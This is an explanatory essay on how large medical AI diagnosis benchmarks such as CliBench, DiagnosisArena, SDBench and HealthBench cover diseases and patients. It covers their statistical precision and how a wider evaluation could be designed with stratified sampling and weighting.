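Rewriting cases adds some information, though less than the number of items suggests. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues measured how often models' advice on managing patients, rather than their diagnoses, could cause harm. Its 1,100 items are 100 original cases and ten variants of each, with changes to details that should not affect the advice.

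A model that gives dangerous advice on one version of a case will often do the same on the others. Wu and colleagues measured this similarity as a correlation between 0.5 and 0.85, where 1 would mean identical results on every version. A standard formula converts the items into an equivalent number of independent cases:

effective number of cases = number of items ÷ [1 + (versions per case − 1) × correlation]

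The 1,100 items consist of 11 versions of each of 100 cases, so they provide as much statistical information as between 116 and 183 independent cases. Wu and colleagues accounted for this by calculating their confidence intervals from the 100 original cases.

That is still enough to reveal large differences between systems. The safest system made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases, and the least safe in 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. But Wu and colleagues picked cases that were clinically significant and detailed enough to use, so these percentages do not measure how often harm would occur among ordinary patients.

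Running a model several times on the same tasks can also make its score look more precise than it is. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do physicians' work in an electronic record system, such as ordering tests, prescribing medicines and writing notes. Each model attempted 100 tasks three times. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 46.3% plus or minus 1.2 points.

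The 1.2 points appear to describe the variation between the three runs. They do not account for the choice of tasks, and a different 100 tasks could change the score by up to about ten points. GPT-5.5's lead over second-placed Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 31.7%, is still probably real. Even if the two models had attempted different tasks, the interval for the gap would be about 1 to 28 points.

### Scores for single specialties

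The same studies support much weaker conclusions about individual specialties. Tu and colleagues divided their 159 scenarios into six groups.

| Specialty | Scenarios | Was AMIE significantly more accurate than the doctors? |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterology | 33 | No |
| Neurology | 32 | Only when graders counted six or more diagnoses |
| Respiratory medicine | 32 | Yes |
| Cardiology | 31 | No |
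| Internal medicine | 16 | Yes |
| Obstetrics, gynaecology and urology | 15 | No |

If AMIE's true lead over doctors were 12 points in every specialty, small tests would probably still show a significant lead in some specialties and not in others. A test with 32 scenarios would find a significant difference only about one time in five, and a test with 15 only about one time in nine, if AMIE's and the doctors' answers were independent. The results therefore don't show that AMIE is better than doctors at diagnosing lung disease but no better at diagnosing heart disease.

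The significant results may also exaggerate AMIE's lead. With 16 internal medicine scenarios, a measured gap has to be around 30 points to reach significance under the same assumptions, so a true lead of 12 points would reach it only if chance inflated the measured gap. Tu and colleagues warn that their study "was not powered or designed" to compare specialties, and that some specialties may have had harder scenarios.

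PhysicianBench covers 21 specialties, but very unevenly. Endocrinology and haematology have ten tasks each, dermatology has two, and oncology and rheumatology have one each. Liu and colleagues combine the specialties into eight groups to compare models. GPT-5.5 led in every group except kidney and urinary disease, where it scored 29.2% and three Claude models each scored 33.3%. These percentages match seven and eight successes in 24 attempts, so one more success for GPT-5.5 would have produced a tie.

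Only 13 of the 100 tasks mainly concern diagnosis and the interpretation of results, so at least eight of the 21 specialties have none. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% on these tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.6%, a difference of one attempt out of 39. With 13 tasks, a score of 46% has an uncertainty interval of about 23% to 71%. GPT-5.5's much larger overall lead is therefore not good evidence that it is better at diagnosis.

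NOHARM has ten original cases in each of ten specialties, so no specialty depends on one or two cases, but ten is still very few. If a model made potentially severe errors in two of the ten kidney cases, its true rate of such errors in similar cases could be from 6% to 51%. If it made none, the rate could still be as high as 26%. The benchmark has no separate group for psychiatry, oncology or surgery, so it provides no score for those specialties.

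A small test confined to one specialty can be more informative about that specialty than a larger test that mixes specialties. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, the model chose the right diagnosis from a list in 22 of 29 cases (76%, Wilson interval 58% to 88%).

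## What the larger benchmarks cover and leave out

Several newer test sets have more than 1,000 cases, enough to reduce the margin of error on a model's overall accuracy to about three percentage points, compared with 13 for the median study in Takita and colleagues' review. Which diseases a test covers depends more on where its cases come from than on how many it has. Hospital records leave out people who never needed a hospital, and medical journals include little ordinary illness.

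### Hospital records

Ma and colleagues built CliBench's diagnosis test from 1,081 hospital admissions, sampled evenly across ICD-10-CM chapters. Their records contain 2,837 different diagnosis codes. Each patient has 13 diagnoses on average, and some have as many as 39.

The test contains about 14,100 diagnoses, an average of five per code. Common conditions such as high blood pressure probably account for a large share, which would leave most codes with one or two patients.

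Ma and colleagues set aside a second group of admissions for training models. It has 119,211 admissions and 15,920 codes, which is 110 times as many admissions as the test set but only 5.6 times as many codes. Part of the difference arises because sampling evenly across chapters gave the test set more variety than a random sample of the same size would have. The rest arises because most patients added to a large collection have diseases that are already in it. Even the training group includes less than a quarter of the codes in ICD-10-CM, although many of the missing codes describe unusual accidents or minor variants of a disease.

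A model taking the test has to list all of a patient's diagnoses, and its result is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's diagnoses that are in the patient's record. Recall is the share of the recorded diagnoses that the model lists. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a patient has 13 recorded diagnoses and the model lists 16, seven of them correct, its precision is 44%, its recall is 54% and its F1 score is 48%. Ma and colleagues pool the diagnoses of all patients before calculating the score, so patients with many diagnoses affect it more.

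The table shows F1 scores from 2024 for three models. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the best of those tested. The two Llama models, from Meta, have 70 billion and 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| ICD-10-CM level | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (70 billion) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 73 | 68 | 55 |
| Block | 55 | 52 | 29 |
| Category | 42 | 40 | 17 |
| Subcategory | 32 | 25 | 8 |
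| Full code | 28 | 20 | 5 |

Newer models have replaced all three, but the pattern still matters when interpreting chapter scores. A hospital patient with 13 diagnoses usually has at least one in each of several common chapters, such as circulatory disease, so a model can score well by naming common conditions. The smallest Llama model scored 55 for chapters and only 5 for full codes. A high chapter score is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise the individual diseases in each chapter.

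Some of the correct diagnoses also appear in the model's input, which includes the patient's medical history, current medicines and diagnoses from any previous admission. Ma and colleagues included the earlier diagnoses because doctors often carry them over from one admission to the next. But if a woman with 12 long-standing conditions came into hospital because of tuberculosis of the spine, a model that copied the 12 from her history and missed the tuberculosis would still have an F1 score of 96%.

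An experiment with GPT-3.5 suggests that models rely heavily on this part of the record. When Ma and colleagues removed the medical record at admission, the model's full-code score fell from 20 to 5. Removing the laboratory results lowered it only to 17, and removing the radiology report only to about 18. Copying can't explain the whole drop, because the admission record also describes the present illness and the physical examination.

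CliBench therefore tests models on fewer new diagnoses than its 2,837 codes suggest. To know how many diseases a model had to identify on its own, a reader would need a count of the conditions that doctors first identified during the admission.

The reference diagnoses are billing codes, which can hide doctors' uncertainty. If a diagnosis is still "probable" or "suspected" when an inpatient is discharged, the official coding guidelines direct US hospitals to code it as if it were confirmed. A confirmed case of tuberculosis and a suspected one can therefore have the same reference diagnosis.

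MIMIC-IV, the database behind CliBench, includes only adults, so the test can't measure how well a model diagnoses childhood illness. The test set is fairly balanced between men and women, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is uneven by race and type of insurance because the hospital's records are.

*MSDiagnosis*, which Hou and colleagues published in 2024, has 2,225 patient records from 12 hospital departments. It follows a doctor's work more closely than CliBench does because the model makes a preliminary diagnosis, weighs the alternatives, and then revises its answer using test results. The departments average 185 records each, which is enough to score a typical department with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. But a department can treat hundreds of diseases, so scores for individual diseases would be less precise.

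### Many tests from one hospital

CliBench's records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as do those in several other tests that look independent of it. In *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*, Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert (2024) published the abdominal cases that they and their colleagues had used to test Llama 2 models. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Cardiac Disease* contains patients from the same database whose main diagnosis was one of 20 heart diseases. Ferber and colleagues also took MIRA's 574 cases from that database. Michigan Public reported that the emergency patients in Brodeur and colleagues' study of o1 were treated at Beth Israel too.

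Together, these tests cover more diseases than any one of them does, but they all share one hospital's patients, equipment and habits of writing notes. If its doctors routinely order a scan that a smaller hospital can't provide, a model may do well on all five tests but struggle at the smaller hospital. The mix of diseases is also local. Tuberculosis is much less common in Boston than in many parts of Africa and Asia, where a doctor who saw the man with back pain would have had more reason to suspect it from the start.

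As with the three EyeRounds tests, the same patient could appear in more than one of the tests drawn from MIMIC-IV, so their results are not fully independent.

### Cases from medical journals

Benchmarks built from journal case reports avoid some of these problems because the reports come from many hospitals and countries. DiagnosisArena has 1,113 cases from ten leading journals, covering 28 specialties. Zhu and colleagues chose these journals because their reports are detailed and usually describe difficult cases.

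Journals often publish a case because it was difficult to diagnose. An editor has little reason to print a report of a typical chest infection that cleared up with antibiotics. A report is more likely to appear if the disease is rare, or if a common disease looked like something else. The doctors also need to have reached a diagnosis, so journals rarely describe patients whose symptoms went away without explanation.

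Benchmarks built from published case reports can reward a model for favouring rare diseases, because journal editors prefer unusual cases. Suppose a set of symptoms has two possible causes, and the common one accounts for 95% of patients in a clinic but only 20% of published reports. A model that always named the rare cause would score 80% on the published cases and 5% in the clinic.

The cases in DiagnosisArena are even less typical than those in the journals they come from. Zhu and colleagues started with 4,175 reports and gave each one twice to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Baichuan-M1. If any of the six attempts produced the right diagnosis, they discarded the case as too easy. They also used AI models to check that each remaining case contained enough information to reach the diagnosis, which left 1,783 cases.

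They then gave these cases to another model, DeepSeek-R1, eight times each, and dropped those where its answers did not converge on a diagnosis close to the correct one. Doctors removed cases with missing information or an ambiguous diagnosis. The final 1,113 cases are 27% of the original reports.

This selection makes the benchmark good at separating strong models, but its scores don't measure accuracy on journal cases in general. Suppose a model can diagnose 70 of 100 reports. If the filter removes 55 of those 70, the model will score 15 out of 45, or 33%.

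The filter also puts the three models used for it at a disadvantage, because it kept only cases they had already failed. Some of o1's large lead over Baichuan-M1 when no answer options are given may therefore reflect the filter rather than a difference in ability. OpenAI's o3, which the filter did not use, scored 51.1% in 2025.

Removing easy cases can change disease coverage too. If skin diseases are easier to recognise from a written description than kidney diseases, more of the removed cases will be skin cases. Within each disease, filtering will tend to remove patients with typical symptoms. A benchmark could then include a common disease without testing whether a model recognises its usual form.

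CPC-Bench draws its cases from a single series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a doctor reasons through a difficult case before learning the answer. Buckley and colleagues (2025) collected 7,102 of these cases, going back to 1923, and about 1,000 of the journal's picture quizzes. From these they built ten tasks, including choosing the next test and interpreting images. On 377 recent cases, o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% and among its first ten in 84%.

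A century of cases includes diseases that a single decade might miss. But the whole series comes from Massachusetts General Hospital, also in Boston, and every case was chosen to teach other doctors. Kanjee and colleagues took their 70 cases from the same series as CPC-Bench.

### Microsoft's two sets of cases

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that used both journal cases and hospital records. Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The researchers tested MAI-DxO, a system that directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who discuss a case, decide what to ask and order tests. It updates its working diagnosis and plans as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

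*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, starts each case with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The system being tested can then ask a question, order a test or give its final answer. A second program, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and replies to each request. When the system gives its final diagnosis, a third program rates it from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also estimates what the tests would have cost.

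The table gives the results from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

If the 83% is based on all 304 complex cases, its 95% confidence interval is 78% to 87%, so chance in the choice of cases cannot explain a 47-point lead. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* had already reported in 2025 that MAI-DxO, running on o3, scored 85.5% on cases from the same journal. It also compared the system with 21 physicians from the US and UK.

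The emergency cases are the more useful addition for judging coverage. The complex cases left open the possibility that MAI-DxO was good at medical puzzles but no better than a doctor at diagnosing everyday illness. Its lead over physicians shrank from 47 points on the complex cases to 33 on the emergency cases, mainly because the physicians did better. That lead is still large, which makes it much harder to argue that the system's advantage is limited to rare diseases.

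The physicians were generalists working alone, and EconoTimes points out that the study did not include teams of specialists. Most would refer a patient with a hard-to-diagnose illness to a specialist, so their 36% accuracy is a poor estimate of how often a hospital would reach the right diagnosis. The comparison is fairer for the emergency cases, because generalists diagnose many of these patients themselves.

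The new emergency cases add limited variety. Nori and colleagues list two sources of real patients, the journal's series from Massachusetts General Hospital and MIMIC. The emergency cases therefore appear to come from Beth Israel, which would mean that the study covers patients from two large teaching hospitals in one city. Nori and colleagues describe the MIMIC cases as similar in form to discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries when a patient leaves hospital, after they have made a diagnosis, and may emphasise the facts that support it.

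A system that orders its own tests, rather than reading a fixed description, may request a test that the patient never had. The gatekeeper then makes up a realistic result, so that the system cannot infer which tests matter from which results exist. However, the invented result may be wrong for that patient's disease, so a sensible request could produce a misleading answer.

To repeat the test, other researchers need a licence from the journal for the complex cases, and training and approved access for the hospital records. The only cases open to everyone are five invented ones, meant for trying out the software and not for measuring accuracy.

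Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel talk to MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with those of physicians who see the patients independently. The test would use patients who have not yet been diagnosed instead of edited records, but it would still take place at the same hospital. The company has not given a start date.

### Conversations and collections of tasks

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) uses 5,000 conversations about health instead of patient records. The users in these conversations are either members of the public or health professionals. Doctors wrote marking criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, and a language model checks replies against them.

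The 262 physicians who helped build HealthBench had trained in 26 specialties and practised in 60 countries. This range is a strength, because a cardiologist and a family doctor will notice different faults in a reply. People sometimes describe the benchmark itself as covering 26 specialties, but a radiologist on the panel may have written criteria for a conversation about a sore throat. The number of specialties therefore doesn't show how many conversations concern heart disease, or whether any concern a particular rare illness.

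Arora and colleagues instead group the HealthBench conversations into seven themes, such as recognising emergencies, asking for missing information and responding when the facts are uncertain. Many of the conversations have no reference diagnosis. A good reply to someone with chest pain may be to call an ambulance, whatever the cause. HealthBench can show whether a model gives that advice, which matters more to the patient than the name of the disease. However, a high score does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

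HealthBench includes the kind of early, vague complaint that hospital records and journals leave out. But many of its conversations are synthetic, so they have no later test result to show what was wrong. For example, the same conversation about back pain could come from someone with a strained muscle or tuberculosis.

For *MedHELM* (2025), Bedi, Cui and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to divide medical work into five categories: clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients, helping with research, and administration. These contain 22 subcategories and 121 tasks. The team assembled 35 benchmarks that together cover every subcategory, only one of which is supporting diagnosis.

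A hospital that wants one model for many jobs needs a benchmark as broad as MedHELM. MedHELM has at least one benchmark for each category of work, but its diagnostic benchmarks can still be narrow. A model could also raise its overall result by writing better notes, without diagnosing anyone more accurately. Anyone using MedHELM to judge diagnosis should check which patients each benchmark in that subcategory contains.

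### What audits of benchmarks have found

Zhu and colleagues compare DiagnosisArena with 12 other medical benchmarks, and their list shows how unevenly the sources are used.

| Source | Benchmarks | Questions or cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exams and question banks | 8 | 16,891 |
| PubMed articles | 3 | 75,114 |
| Hospital records | 1 | 74 |

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the items come from the hospital benchmark. The list is not exhaustive and omits CliBench. Including it would raise the number of hospital cases to more than 1,100, which would still be only about 1% of the items.

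RareArena, the largest benchmark, accounts for 72,661 of the items from PubMed articles and is about 65 times as large as DiagnosisArena. Despite its size, it leaves out most of what a family doctor sees because it is about rare diseases.

Broader audits have found related problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* assessed 53 medical benchmarks using MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria that follows a benchmark from its design to its upkeep after release. It found that the benchmarks were widely disconnected from clinical practice, did little to guard against models having seen the questions in training, and did little to test whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The lack of uncertainty testing directly affects coverage, because a benchmark in which every case has a known answer can't test whether a model recognises a patient who needs more investigation before a diagnosis.

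*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a 2025 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, examined 39 benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of medical knowledge, such as licensing exams, and 45% to 69% on tests closer to clinical practice. Models have improved since then, so the exact gap is out of date, but it is still a reason to check what kind of questions a benchmark contains before treating its list of specialties as evidence of breadth. Exam questions from 20 specialties test knowledge of each field, but they may be less informative about how a model performs with patients than 200 records from one ward.

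### Where more cases help

Adding cases has largely fixed the imprecision of overall scores but has helped less with scores for single specialties. DiagnosisArena, by Zhu and colleagues, averages 40 cases in each of its 28 specialties, so a score near 50% in a typical specialty has a margin of error of about 15 points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness, but not to rank two models that differ by ten points. Reducing the margin to five points in every specialty would require about 385 cases in each, or nearly 10,800 in total.

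Even 385 cases per specialty would often be too few to assess a model on single diseases. If they were divided evenly among 100 diseases, each disease would have about four. A model could diagnose all four correctly and still miss more than half of patients with that disease in general.

Collecting more cases from the same source does not fill other gaps. The Beth Israel database excludes children, so another 10,000 admissions under the same rule would add none, and another 10,000 journal reports would still contain few ordinary chest infections. Most of the larger benchmarks also include few people who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong, although family doctors spend much of their day seeing such patients.

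Most of these tests would leave out a case like that of the man with back pain as it stood in the second week of his illness, because he had not been admitted to hospital and no journal would have published his case. HealthBench could include a conversation like one he might have had then, but its marking criteria could not be based on the bone sample that later revealed tuberculosis.

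## Choosing the diseases, patients and case numbers for a wider evaluation

Most large benchmarks take their patients from an existing collection of records. A designer who wants wider coverage can instead start with the patients the model should help, then choose a list to draw cases from, add the groups the list misses, and decide how many cases each group needs.

### Stating the intended use

A statement of intended use names the model's users, their patients, the stage of the illness and the information available. An example is "Family doctors in the United States will give the model their notes from a first visit about a new problem, and it will suggest up to five diagnoses."

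A random sample of all visits to a doctor would consist mainly of people who did not need a new diagnosis. In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *National Ambulatory Medical Care Survey—2019 National Summary Tables*, which covers visits to doctors' offices of all specialties, only 26.5% of about 1.04 billion visits concerned a new problem. Another 36.8% were routine visits for a chronic problem, and 21.6% were for preventive care.

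Restricting the sample to new problems also makes the patients younger. People aged 65 and over account for 36% of all office visits but about 28% of visits for a new problem. The share for children under 15 rises from 11% to 18%.

### Choosing a sampling frame

The designer then needs a sampling frame, the list from which to draw cases. It could list diseases, complaints or visits. The designer could also rank diseases by how much ill health they cause or how much harm results when doctors miss them.

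Sorting cases by ICD-10-CM chapter makes gaps in disease coverage easy to spot, and US hospital records already contain the codes. But doctors assign a code after assessing the patient, so a list of disease codes leaves out people who never get a diagnosis. The chapters also differ greatly in how many patients they represent, according to CDC figures for emergency departments and doctors' offices.

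| ICD-10-CM chapter | Emergency visits, 2022 | Office visits, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Circulatory diseases | 3.6% | 10.3% |
| Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Respiratory diseases | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| Eye diseases | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Infectious and parasitic diseases | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Symptoms and abnormal findings | 25.5% | 8.2% |

Presenting complaints are known when the patient arrives, so a sample based on them includes every cause of a complaint, dangerous or trivial. The most common in emergency departments are abdominal pain (8.4% of visits), chest pain (5.4%), and cough, shortness of breath and fever (3.8% each). Back symptoms account for 2.1%. The ten most common reasons cover only 36% of visits, so a broad test would need a long list of complaints. The list should also vary with age, because fever accounts for about 17% of emergency visits by children under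 15 but is not among the ten leading reasons for people aged 65 and over.

Complaints are a less useful basis for choosing cases from office visits in general. So many patients come for check-ups or follow-up that the most common bodily complaint, shoulder trouble, accounts for only 1.6% of visits.

Sampling **visits to one type of clinic** preserves the real case mix. If researchers take consecutive patients, the overall score estimates the model's accuracy in that clinic without further adjustment. But common conditions take up most of the sample. Among 1,000 random office visits, about 37 would be for type 2 diabetes and only ten for anything in the infectious disease chapter, which includes tuberculosis.

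Selecting by **disease burden** gives more weight to diseases that cause a lot of death and disability. The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), from the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023. Ischaemic heart disease accounted for 193 million, stroke for 157 million and diabetes for 90 million. Infections, nutritional deficiencies and conditions of pregnancy and birth together accounted for 681 million, or 24%.

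This frame suits a test meant to represent the world's health needs, but the ranking depends on the population. According to *Unequal disease burdens*, stroke was the leading cause of lost healthy years in China in 2021, while newborn conditions led worldwide. The estimates also vary in quality. Bhutta (2025) warns in the editorial *Global Burden of Disease 2023* that the study's continued expansion makes its estimates harder to keep accurate and complete. More fundamentally, burden does not measure how hard a condition is to diagnose; road injuries, for example, cause enormous harm, but doctors rarely need help recognising them.

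Choosing diseases by **harm from missed diagnosis** addresses that problem directly. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) multiplied the number of new cases of each disease by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and by the share of those errors that lead to death or permanent disability. They estimate that diagnostic error causes 795,000 deaths or permanent disabilities a year in the US (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000). Fifteen diseases account for 50.7% of the total. The table shows the five that cause the most harm and two others for comparison.

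| Disease | New cases a year | Missed or delayed | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% | 79,000 |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% | 68,000 |
| Blood clots in the veins or lungs | 320,000 | 20.4% | 35,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% | 32,000 |
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 |

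Heart attacks are almost 90 times as common as spinal abscesses but cause only about twice as much harm through misdiagnosis. A test that chose cases in proportion to visits would include many heart attacks and probably no spinal abscesses. The exact ranking of diseases by harm is uncertain, since the plausible range for sepsis alone is 23,000 to 165,000 harms.

A smaller study of hospital patients points to similar diseases. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in the care of 52 of 347 patients. Infections and cardiovascular diseases accounted for 34 of the 61 errors.

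A harm-based list is an imperfect frame for testing models because it reflects doctors' mistakes, and a language model may make different ones. It also counts only missed and delayed diagnoses, so the evaluation needs comparison patients for each dangerous disease who had similar symptoms but a different cause.

For the family-doctor example, visits for a new problem are the best main frame because they match the intended use. A separate set of dangerous diseases could test for the errors that matter most. ICD-10-CM chapters would be more useful for comparing a model's accuracy across medicine as a whole.

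### Groups to add on purpose

Some patients are missing from a random sample because their diseases are rare, and others because the records exclude them.

In *Retrieval-Based Diagnostic Decision Support*, Abdullahi, Mercurio and colleagues (2024) describe most collections of patients as "long-tailed", meaning that a few diagnoses account for most cases and many others have few or none. They also found that a model trained on hospital notes had trouble with diagnoses that had fewer than five training examples, so high accuracy on common diseases does not guarantee high accuracy on rare ones. A system that searched medical abstracts for matching diseases ranked the correct diagnosis higher for the patients whose diagnoses had so few examples.

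RareArena can supply many of the missing diseases. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes its two tasks, which together cover more than 4,000 diseases. The 49,760 screening cases stop before any diagnostic test, such as genome sequencing, and the 22,901 confirmation cases stop just before the final diagnosis. The screening task is closer to what a family doctor faces, but it averages only about 12 cases per disease, so it is better for measuring accuracy on rare diseases as a group than on any one of them.

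Because RareArena's cases come from published articles, designers may also want cases of rare disease from ordinary patient records. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) searched the notes of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV for mentions of rare diseases. Openly available models did poorly. When a model left the right disease out of its first ten suggestions, the patient's record still usually contained at least one typical sign of it. *MIMIC-RD* concludes that the models mostly ranked the disease too low, rather than lacking the relevant information.

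Age coverage is a problem even in tests with no formal age limit. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to sort 18,707 health questions from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench. The table compares the results with visits to US doctors. In the visit figures, children are under 15 and older people are 65 or over.

| Group | Benchmark questions | Emergency visits, 2022 | Office visits, 2019 |
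|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 6.4% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Older people | 4.6% | 21.2% | 36.1% |

Some questions probably came from people in these groups who didn't mention their age, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. It still matters, because the youngest and oldest patients use emergency care most. *Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics* (Cairns, Ashman and Kang, 2024) reports 99 visits a year per 100 infants and 76 per 100 people aged 75 and over, compared with 47 per 100 people overall.

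Selecting older patients takes particular care because many have several diseases. If a breathless woman's record lists heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease, the designer has to decide which condition explains the breathlessness. Leaving such patients out would make the reference diagnoses clearer but the test less realistic.

Pregnancy changes the likely causes of a symptom and the tests a doctor can safely order. Only 1.7% of emergency visits have a main diagnosis in the pregnancy chapter, so a random sample of 500 visits would include about eight of them.

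Low-income settings and languages other than English are largely absent from the benchmarks that Rajkomar and colleagues studied. Of the 18,707 questions, 39 concerned malaria, 25 concerned tuberculosis, and 96.4% were in English. Cases written by local doctors, with only the tests available in their clinics, would be a better test than American cases translated into Swahili, which would test the model's Swahili but still describe the diseases and test results of American patients.

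The last two groups are patients with no disease and patients whose illness remains unexplained. A quarter of emergency visits end with a symptom, such as "chest pain", as the main diagnosis. Some of these patients get better, and others receive a diagnosis later. Designers could follow them for six months and record what happened. They should keep the two groups separate, because reassurance may be right for a healthy patient but dangerous for someone with an undiagnosed cancer.

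Rajkomar and colleagues found some groups to be rare and argue that the benchmarks provide too little evidence to tell whether models perform worse on them. That is reason enough to add these patients.

### Equal or proportional numbers

An evaluation can use ICD-10-CM chapters as strata, the groups from which it draws set numbers of cases. Drawing the same number from each chapter, as CliBench roughly does, makes the chapter scores equally precise. Drawing in proportion to the number of patients makes the overall score more precise but leaves some chapters with almost no cases.

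The table compares these options for 1,552 emergency cases. It uses the 16 disease chapters that the CDC lists separately, so it leaves out birth defects and conditions of newborns. The third option divides half the cases equally among the chapters and the other half in proportion to visits.

| | Equal | Proportional | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury and poisoning | 97 | 386 | 242 |
| Respiratory diseases | 97 | 215 | 156 |
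| Circulatory diseases | 97 | 86 | 92 |
| Eye diseases | 97 | 18 | 58 |
| Tumours | 97 | 5 | 51 |
| Margin of error for overall accuracy | 3.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |

With proportional numbers, a model that got three of the five tumour cases right could have a true accuracy on tumours anywhere from 23% to 88%. The half-and-half design includes ten times as many tumour cases and loses very little overall precision. It is a good default for a test that must provide both an overall score and one for each chapter.

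Unless the numbers are proportional, the overall score needs weighting. Otherwise tumours would count as much as injuries, although emergency departments see about 80 times as many patients with injuries. The weighted estimate and its variance are:

weighted accuracy = sum of (W × p) over all chapters

variance = sum of [W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n] over all chapters

Here W is the chapter's share of patients, p is the model's accuracy on that chapter, and n is the number of cases. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The margins in the table assume an accuracy of 50% in every chapter, which gives the widest margins.

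Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of injuries correctly and 50% of cases in each of the other 15 chapters. The simple average of the chapter scores is 52%. Injuries make up a quarter of the patients, so the accuracy weighted by patient numbers is 57%.

Weighting corrects the balance between chapters but not a biased choice of cases within them. If all the lung cases come from journal reports, weighting them correctly won't make them resemble ordinary lung patients. The weights can also be uncertain. CDC estimates that tumours were the main diagnosis at 59 million office visits in 2019, but the standard error is 25 million, and the agency marks the figure as unreliable.

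### A worked design with 18 chapters

Four of the 22 ICD-10-CM chapters are poor categories for sampling cases in a test across medicine. Three cover symptoms, external causes of injury, and reasons for contact with health services, such as check-ups. The fourth holds special codes, including the one for COVID-19. Designers should still include COVID-19, under another chapter, because the special codes accounted for 3.3% of US emergency visits in 2022, slightly more than the infectious disease chapter.

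That leaves 18 chapters. The number of cases depends on how precise each chapter's score has to be.

| Margin of error in each chapter | Cases per chapter | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 1,746 |
| 5 points | 385 | 6,930 |

These figures again assume an accuracy of 50%. If the model is right 80% of the time, 97 cases give a margin of about eight points.

A margin of error of ten points is enough to find a chapter in which the model does very badly, but not to rank the chapters. The margin for the difference between two chapters is about 14 points, so a 12-point gap could be due to chance. With 18 separate 95% intervals, about one will probably miss the true accuracy even if the researchers do everything right.

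The design still lacks patients with no disease and patients without a diagnosis. Adding 97 of each brings the smaller version to 1,940 cases. Most of the other groups can fit inside the 18 chapters if the designer sets minimum numbers for them. For example, a Kenyan child with malaria counts towards the infectious disease chapter and the minimums for children and low-income settings. Pregnancy already has its own chapter. If the minimums give a group more cases than its share of patients, the weights have to correct for that too.

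### Why single diseases remain uncertain

Even the larger version measures accuracy by chapter, not by disease. If its 6,930 cases were spread equally over 200 diseases, each disease would have about 35 cases and a margin of error of around 17 percentage points. A test with 97 cases for each of the 375 diseases and injuries in the Global Burden of Disease study would need 36,375 cases.

A good chapter score can also hide a disease that the model always misses. If the 97 infectious disease cases include four patients with tuberculosis, the model could miss all four and still score 93% for the chapter.

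A hierarchical model can get more out of small numbers. This is a statistical method, unrelated to the language model under test. It treats the diseases in a group as related and moves each disease's score towards the group's average. The fewer cases a disease has, the further its score moves. In a simple version:

pooled estimate = B × disease's own score + (1 − B) × group average

B = T² ÷ (T² + V)

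T is the standard deviation of true accuracy across the diseases in the group, which the researchers estimate from the results. V is the variance due to chance, roughly p × (1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the group's average accuracy and n is the number of cases of the disease.

Suppose the group's average is 70%, T is ten points, and the model diagnosed one of four tuberculosis cases correctly. B is then 0.16, and the pooled estimate is 63%, with an interval of about 45% to 81%, compared with 5% to 70% from the four cases alone. If the model had diagnosed 25 of 100 tuberculosis cases correctly, the pooled estimate would be 33%, because 100 cases carry much more weight than four.

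The extra precision depends on assuming that the diseases are interchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, researchers have no reason to expect the model to do worse on one than on another. That is doubtful for tuberculosis of the spine, which ICD-10-CM puts in the same chapter as chickenpox but which is much easier to confuse with cancer or a fracture. Researchers could group diseases by complaint instead, or include each disease's rarity in the calculation.

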